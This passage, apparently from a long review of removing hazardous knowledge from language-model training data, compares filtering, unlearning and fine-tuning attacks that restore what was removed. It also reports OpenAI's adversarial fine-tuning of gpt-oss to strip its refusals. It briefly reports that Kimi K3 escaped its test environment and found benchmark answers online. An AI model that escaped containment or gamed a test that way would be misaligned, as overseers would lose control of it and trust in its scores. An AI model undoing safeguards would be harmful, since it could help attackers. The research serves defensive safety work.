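The two studies also define success differently. EleutherAI trained until a fixed budget ran out, while Glarou and Jaggi trained until the model reached a target. EleutherAI has released its models, so someone could run the second kind of test on them by measuring how many tokens they need to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology papers. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

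EleutherAI's measure is more relevant to a developer worried about weapons, because an attacker needs particular facts more than fluent medical prose. But it is a multiple-choice test, and a model can answer such questions without being able to help anyone in a laboratory.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with roughly 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what OpenAI excluded from the model's training data and what happened when the company attacked the model before release. The developers reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several collections of biology text to about half their size.

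The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and a budget of over a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general science questions. They then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions.

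On one written test about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After the attack, it did better than human experts. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company, on one biology test and lower on the others. On a set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser.

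A model reaches OpenAI's "High capability" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the attacked model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues add that other open-weight models already scored at or near the released model's level on most biology tests. They did not attack those models, whose worst-case scores may therefore be higher.

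None of this shows that excluding biology text kept the scores down. Wallace and colleagues checked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was about equally good at general science and mathematics but was trained without the cut in biology text. They gave both models the same training to reduce refusals. If halving the biology text had worked, o4-mini should have been clearly better at biology, but the two scored about the same, and the researchers write that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

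One of the Deep Ignorance researchers counts this as a negative result for filtering, and as a test of halving the data it is one. But halving a subject is very different from removing it. If the loss on biology followed a power law in the amount of biology text, with an exponent of 0.05 (an invented value), training on half as much would raise it by

2^0.05 − 1 ≈ 3.5%.

Most well-known facts would still appear in many of the remaining documents. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the hazard filter, since the researchers mention only one difference in filtering, the cut in biology text. OpenAI has not published what the hazard filter removed.

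The researchers also find some reassurance in the result. If a model trained on half the biology text is as good at biology as one trained on all of it, an attacker probably can't improve it quickly by training it on the missing half, but only because the model already knows the material.

### From small models to large ones

| Study | Method | Parameters | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
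| EleutherAI | Document filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Still below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio |
| EleutherAI | Circuit breaking alone | 6.9 billion | Same | Failed far sooner |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filtering; token replacement | 1.8 billion | Until loss matched the unfiltered model | 1.5 times and 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues | Filtering; Selective Gradient Masking | 254 million | Until loss matched | 85–92 million tokens; 92 million |
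| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 254 million | Until loss matched | 13 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | Filtering; GRAM | 800 million | 0.5 million tokens | Both held up |
| Roland and colleagues | MaxEnt | 800 million | 0.5 million tokens | Almost full recovery |
| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning, then distillation | 100 million | Up to 500 steps | Close to filtering in the best cases |
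| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering; token filtering | 1.03 billion | Until loss matched | 0.10 million tokens; 0.23 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering with RMU; with DETER | 1.03 billion | Until loss matched | 0.15 million tokens; 2.09 million |
| Wallace and colleagues | Hazard filter and half the biology text | About 120 billion | Reinforcement learning with a browser | Mostly below o3; no visible effect from halving the text |

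The ranking of the methods by how hard they are to undo is the result most likely to hold for larger models. In every direct comparison, on models from 100 million to 6.9 billion parameters, filtering was harder to undo than unlearning or circuit breaking used alone. The number of training tokens needed to restore the knowledge is unlikely to hold for larger models, because it varies so much with the test even among small ones.

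Researchers also disagree about whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow, mostly because they measure the amount of retraining differently. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing document filtering took slightly fewer tokens in the largest model than in the smallest. Because the largest model had trained on about nine times as much text, the retraining needed fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found the same kind of decline for all their methods, and it was steepest for RMU.

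Roland and colleagues report the opposite trend across seven model sizes up to 5 billion parameters, with larger filtered models regaining less of their lost performance. But every attack used the same half a million tokens, while the amount of virology in the full training text grew with the model. At 800 million parameters, the attacker had about 1.3% as much virology as the filter had removed. By the same proportions, it would be about 0.2% at 5 billion. Real attackers could use more text on a bigger model.

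DETER's results are more encouraging, because its advantage over filtering grew as model size increased. Undoing DETER took 3 times as much further training as undoing filtering at the low end and 20 times as much at the high end. But these figures come from one pretraining run at each size, and Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression in the largest model than in the others. They caution that the trend may not continue in bigger models or for subjects that are actually hazardous.

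In the table, only gpt-oss-120b is close in size to a leading open-weight model, and OpenAI did not train an unfiltered copy of it for comparison. Doing so would mean paying for a second full pretraining run.

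## What a model can still do by looking things up or reasoning

Putting excluded material into a model's context takes far less than a fine-tuning attack, which needs training text and some computing power. If a florist lists her mobile number on her website, an assistant with a search tool can open the page and copy the number into its answer, even if the developer removed every copy from the training text.

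Excluding the number from the training data still helps the florist. Once she takes it off the website, the assistant can no longer read it there, whereas a memorised number would stay in the weights until the developer retrained the model. The company behind a hosted assistant can also run a phone-number detector on search results, and a few pages per question are much easier to check than trillions of training tokens. But whoever downloads an open-weight model chooses the search tool and decides whether to check its results.

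### An exam with the answer on the page

In EleutherAI's open-book test, each of the 1,000 questions came with the abstract of a biology paper. The researchers wanted each question to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well with the abstract in the context, so although filtering had removed knowledge of the subject, the filtered models could still understand text about it.

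Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. It scrambles the activations on pasted text as well, so the models tended to miss the right answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. A vaccine researcher who wanted a summary of the same paper would presumably get a poor one. None of the tested defences, including this one, withstood someone who could both fine-tune the model and supply text.

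Supplied text can help even when it doesn't contain the answer. In another test, the researchers put 16 solved questions in the prompt before the real one. The filtered models were less resistant to this than models with circuit breaking, and using both methods together fixed the weakness. Sixteen examples can't have taught the models much biology, so they probably helped with the multiple-choice format.

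An abstract is also very little text by current standards. The 24,453 papers in EleutherAI's fine-tuning attack, which went through them twice, had an average length of

305,000,000 / (2 × 24,453) ≈ 6,200 tokens.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, accepts about a million tokens of context, enough for 160 papers of that length. Someone who knew which papers to include could put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, if the model can use that much text at once. Nobody seems to have repeated the open-book test with that much text.

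EleutherAI argued that lookup is a limited concern because anyone who can search for the right paper can do so without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for a single question but much weaker if the model reads 160 papers, identifies where they disagree and drafts a plan. For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. A company could connect a filtered model to a library of dual-use papers for vetted users only. GRAM's removable modules serve the same purpose, but a library is easier to update.

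Sometimes the model finds the text without the user's help. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, escaped from an isolated test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A developer who relies on a model lacking certain knowledge therefore has to control what the model can access, as well as its training data.

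### Joining up scattered hints

Most filters evaluate each document separately, so they can miss a fact that no single document states but several together imply. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to combine hints from different training documents and state the conclusion when none of the hints are in its context.

In 2024, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with geography. They fine-tuned a language model on distances between well-known cities and a city they labeled only with a code number. The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

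Three distances are enough to identify an unnamed city. Paris, for example, is about 5,800 km from New York, 9,700 km from Tokyo and 3,200 km from Cairo. The distance from New York places the city on a circle. The distance from Tokyo gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and the distance from Cairo shows which point is correct. A filter that deleted every document containing the word "Paris" would not have removed training text that gave these distances without naming the city.

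The same researchers trained a model on the results of individual coin flips, and it could identify whether the coin was biased. But they found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complex patterns. Their training text also consisted entirely of hints, whereas on the web the relevant hints might be a few sentences among trillions of tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recover an excluded fact this way, but it doesn't let us estimate well how often this happens.

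Some idealised arithmetic shows why it matters how many hints survive the filter. Suppose a missing fact has 64 equally likely candidates, and each hint rules out half of those that remain. After h hints, the best guess is right with probability

2^h / 64.

With no hints, the model has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the fact correctly. With three hints the chance is 1 in 8, and with six the model can be certain. If a developer deleted every statement of the fact but left six such hints, a model able to combine them could still work it out. A random gift-card code can't be worked out this way because it leaves no such hints.

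### A model that stops in 1930

A larger gap in the training text gives a better idea of how much a model can reconstruct. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to then.

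Later facts got through the date filter, even though a date ought to be one of the easiest things to filter on, since most publications carry one. Some documents have the wrong date in their records, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers removed documents using a classifier that looks for short word sequences from after the period, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

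The leaked knowledge is patchy. When someone asked who was president in 1936, talkie correctly named Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, but it gave 1937 as the year he left office, when in fact he served until his death in 1945.

Modern knowledge could also get in through the tools used to build talkie. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so a program has to transcribe every page from a scan. Levine and colleagues found that the more accurate modern transcription models sometimes insert modern facts. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers in post-training. After this stage the smaller version wrote in listicles, a style it is very unlikely to have learned from Edwardian etiquette manuals.

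talkie's text contains no programming languages, because there were no digital computers. To see whether it could learn to program from examples, the researchers put several Python functions in its context and asked it to complete another. They gave it 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. This is a generous rule. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt, it still gets credit for about one such problem in ten:

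1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Even by this rule, talkie did far worse than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. Its correct answers were all one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In its most impressive answer, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder. The decoder differs only in having a minus sign in place of a plus, but getting it right still required inferring that decoding reverses encoding.

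Larger versions did better, though the improvement was slow. Some of talkie's weakness in using the examples may also come from bad transcription of its training text. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

talkie is encouraging for developers who exclude data, because a model of this size could not rebuild programming from a handful of examples. But its training text lacked everything related to computers, while a model with a biology filter still reads about chemistry, medicine and most of biology. It is also far weaker than the systems that developers worry about.

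### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

The best public measurements of removing a skill come from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. It removed security-related data from the training set of its commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the model with a version trained on that data.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. As that training expanded, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier's statement that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is only partly right, because someone had included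 the security tasks in its training.

Moonshot's internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and the software's usual protections stay on. To pass, the model has to make the program run code the model has chosen. The unfiltered version of the model had three attempts at each task.

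| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The removal cost the model 9.5 points. As a share of what the new training would otherwise have added, that is

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%.

The released model kept the other 83% of the gain. This calculation probably makes the removal look a little weaker than it was, because the unfiltered version scored near the maximum. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which the removal doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

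Another way to adjust for this is to estimate the chance of success on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard, every model had three attempts and the attempts were independent, a model that solves a share s of the tasks would succeed on each attempt with probability

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3).

That gives about 13% for K3, 43% for the released K3.1 Pro and 54% for the unfiltered version, so the removal took away 28% of the unfiltered version's gain over K3. This correction is only rough because real tasks differ in difficulty. By either method, the released model kept most of the gain.

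### Where the remaining skill came from

K3.1 Pro is a weak test of data exclusion because Moonshot started from a model it had already trained. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining was already in the weights, so Moonshot mostly stopped the model from getting more practice. Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost most of its effect when it started partway through pretraining, and Moonshot started later than that.

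The rest of this ability may have come from reinforcement learning on ordinary programming. A model that learns to find out why a program crashes, try a fix and read the error message is also learning most of what it needs to build an exploit. Some security material may also have got past the filter, as later history got into talkie's training text. Moonshot's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing them would require pretraining a large model without security text and giving it the same reinforcement learning on programming, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

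The released model still codes very well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But without a coding score for the unfiltered version, it is hard to know whether the removal made the model any worse at coding.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that push the limit of what AI can do in hacking, rather than make K3.1 Pro incapable of it. Maier adds that Moonshot considers the model weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also argues that dangerous abilities should spread gradually, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

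It may also have had legal reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that look for software flaws.

The 9.5-point difference could matter more than it seems to by Moonshot's own standard, because the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, while the released model scores below it. So an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gains less from the released model than they would have from the unfiltered one. But this comparison depends on a single internal test, and DeepSeek's model would presumably score lower too if its developer had removed the same data.

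Moonshot published the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. At one byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which is too much for a home computer but not for a rented cluster.

Outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, but to check the effect of the removal they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot does not appear to have released. The closest government test is of the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by British and American institutes, includes a benchmark in which the model is given a flaw and must produce a working exploit. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study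 shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. No equivalent test of K3.1 Pro seems to have come out.

### The dispute over open weights

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since become more critical of the method. In autumn 2026 he argued that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in the context. The experiments he worked on had already shown both weaknesses, and he now thinks the paper should have put more emphasis on them and less on what filtering can do.

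O'Brien has also changed his mind about the argument that a model adds little for someone who already has a search engine. That argument dates from 2025, when people mostly used models as chatbots. Although he can program, he finds that AI agents running his experiments around the clock help him enormously. By the same reasoning, an attacker who has all the right papers could still gain a lot from a model that does the work.

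O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. When others asked which companies he meant, he pointed to Moonshot, whose modest result produced headlines about curbed hacking skills, though Moonshot's own claims were narrower. One sceptic replied that developers who advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. The coding scores of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro suggest otherwise, since they are close to those of the leading closed models.

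O'Brien wants an open-weight model that neither learns the target domain nor reasons about it when someone supplies the text. We can at least imagine such a model for virology, and circuit breaking is a first attempt at it. The goal is harder to make sense of for hacking, because the text an attacker supplies is ordinary source code.

Another objection is that a capable model will work out what is missing. A user could describe what a device or process should do without naming it, and a model with a good grasp of physics and chemistry might arrive at the design. Critics add that the model would use the same abilities that make it useful for everything else, so a developer could prevent this only by also removing the neighbouring sciences or making the model worse at reasoning.

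Defenders of filtering can accept much of this and reply that it still makes an attack more expensive. Suppose, as an invented example, that a published paper identifies which of ten possible procedures works, and that each takes two weeks to try in a laboratory. With the paper, an attacker needs one trial. Without it, the average number of trials is

(10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5,

so the work takes about 11 weeks instead of two. If a better model can rule out seven of the ten procedures by reasoning, the average falls to two trials, or four weeks. The filter's benefit shrinks as models improve, even though the missing paper is still missing.

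Delay can be useful too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. During that gap, software companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before an equally good model is free to download. Anything that lengthens the gap gives them more time to do this.

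Moonshot's removal would not lengthen it by much. The company was promoting K3 in Shanghai on 17 July and announced K3.1 Pro 14 weeks later. If the unfiltered model's skill had grown steadily over that period, losing 17% of the gain would equal

0.17 × 14 ≈ 2.4 weeks,

or about four weeks with the correction for repeated attempts. Progress is rarely that steady, and a filter applied from the start of pretraining might do better. But a few weeks is short compared with the time many organisations take to update their software.

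EleutherAI recommends filtering as one of several defences and says that open-weight developers may also need measures outside the model, such as monitoring how people use and modify it. But defences inside an open-weight model tend to fail together, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can usually also give it documents and tools.

### What a model can find by trial and error

Whether re-derivation is a real threat depends largely on how quickly a model can check its guesses. In software, a model can run an exploit, see within seconds whether it works, and use any error message to improve the next attempt. This is probably why removing security data had so little effect on K3.1 Pro. A published exploit saves the model some work, but a model that has the source code and can run it can often write its own exploit.

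The same model did well at another task with quick feedback. Moonshot had it build a simulation of a walking human on top of an open anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 rounds, it went from a figure that collapsed within seconds to one that walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the training rewards did not improve the arm movements, it ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. Maier reports that it also found and corrected 36 errors in the calculation of the shoulder muscles' leverage. This is one anecdote from the model's developer, and people had designed the task. Still, the model found those errors by testing, so removing documents from its training text would not necessarily have stopped it from finding them.

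In biology, checking a guess usually takes cells, equipment and days or weeks. A model can propose ten plausible mutations, but it often can't determine by reasoning alone which one has the predicted effect. Filtering out the measured results therefore protects more than filtering out hacking tutorials, at least until simulations can replace the measurements or the attacker has a laboratory to test the model's suggestions.

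No published test measures how much filtered biology a leading model of late 2026 could reconstruct. EleutherAI's models have 6.9 billion parameters and no training as agents, so their failure on the closed-book questions is weak evidence about a model with hundreds of times as many parameters and weeks of reinforcement learning. A useful experiment would give a large filtered model a long time to reason, without a search tool, and ask it for findings that were not in its training text. To keep the experiment safe, researchers could use a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine.
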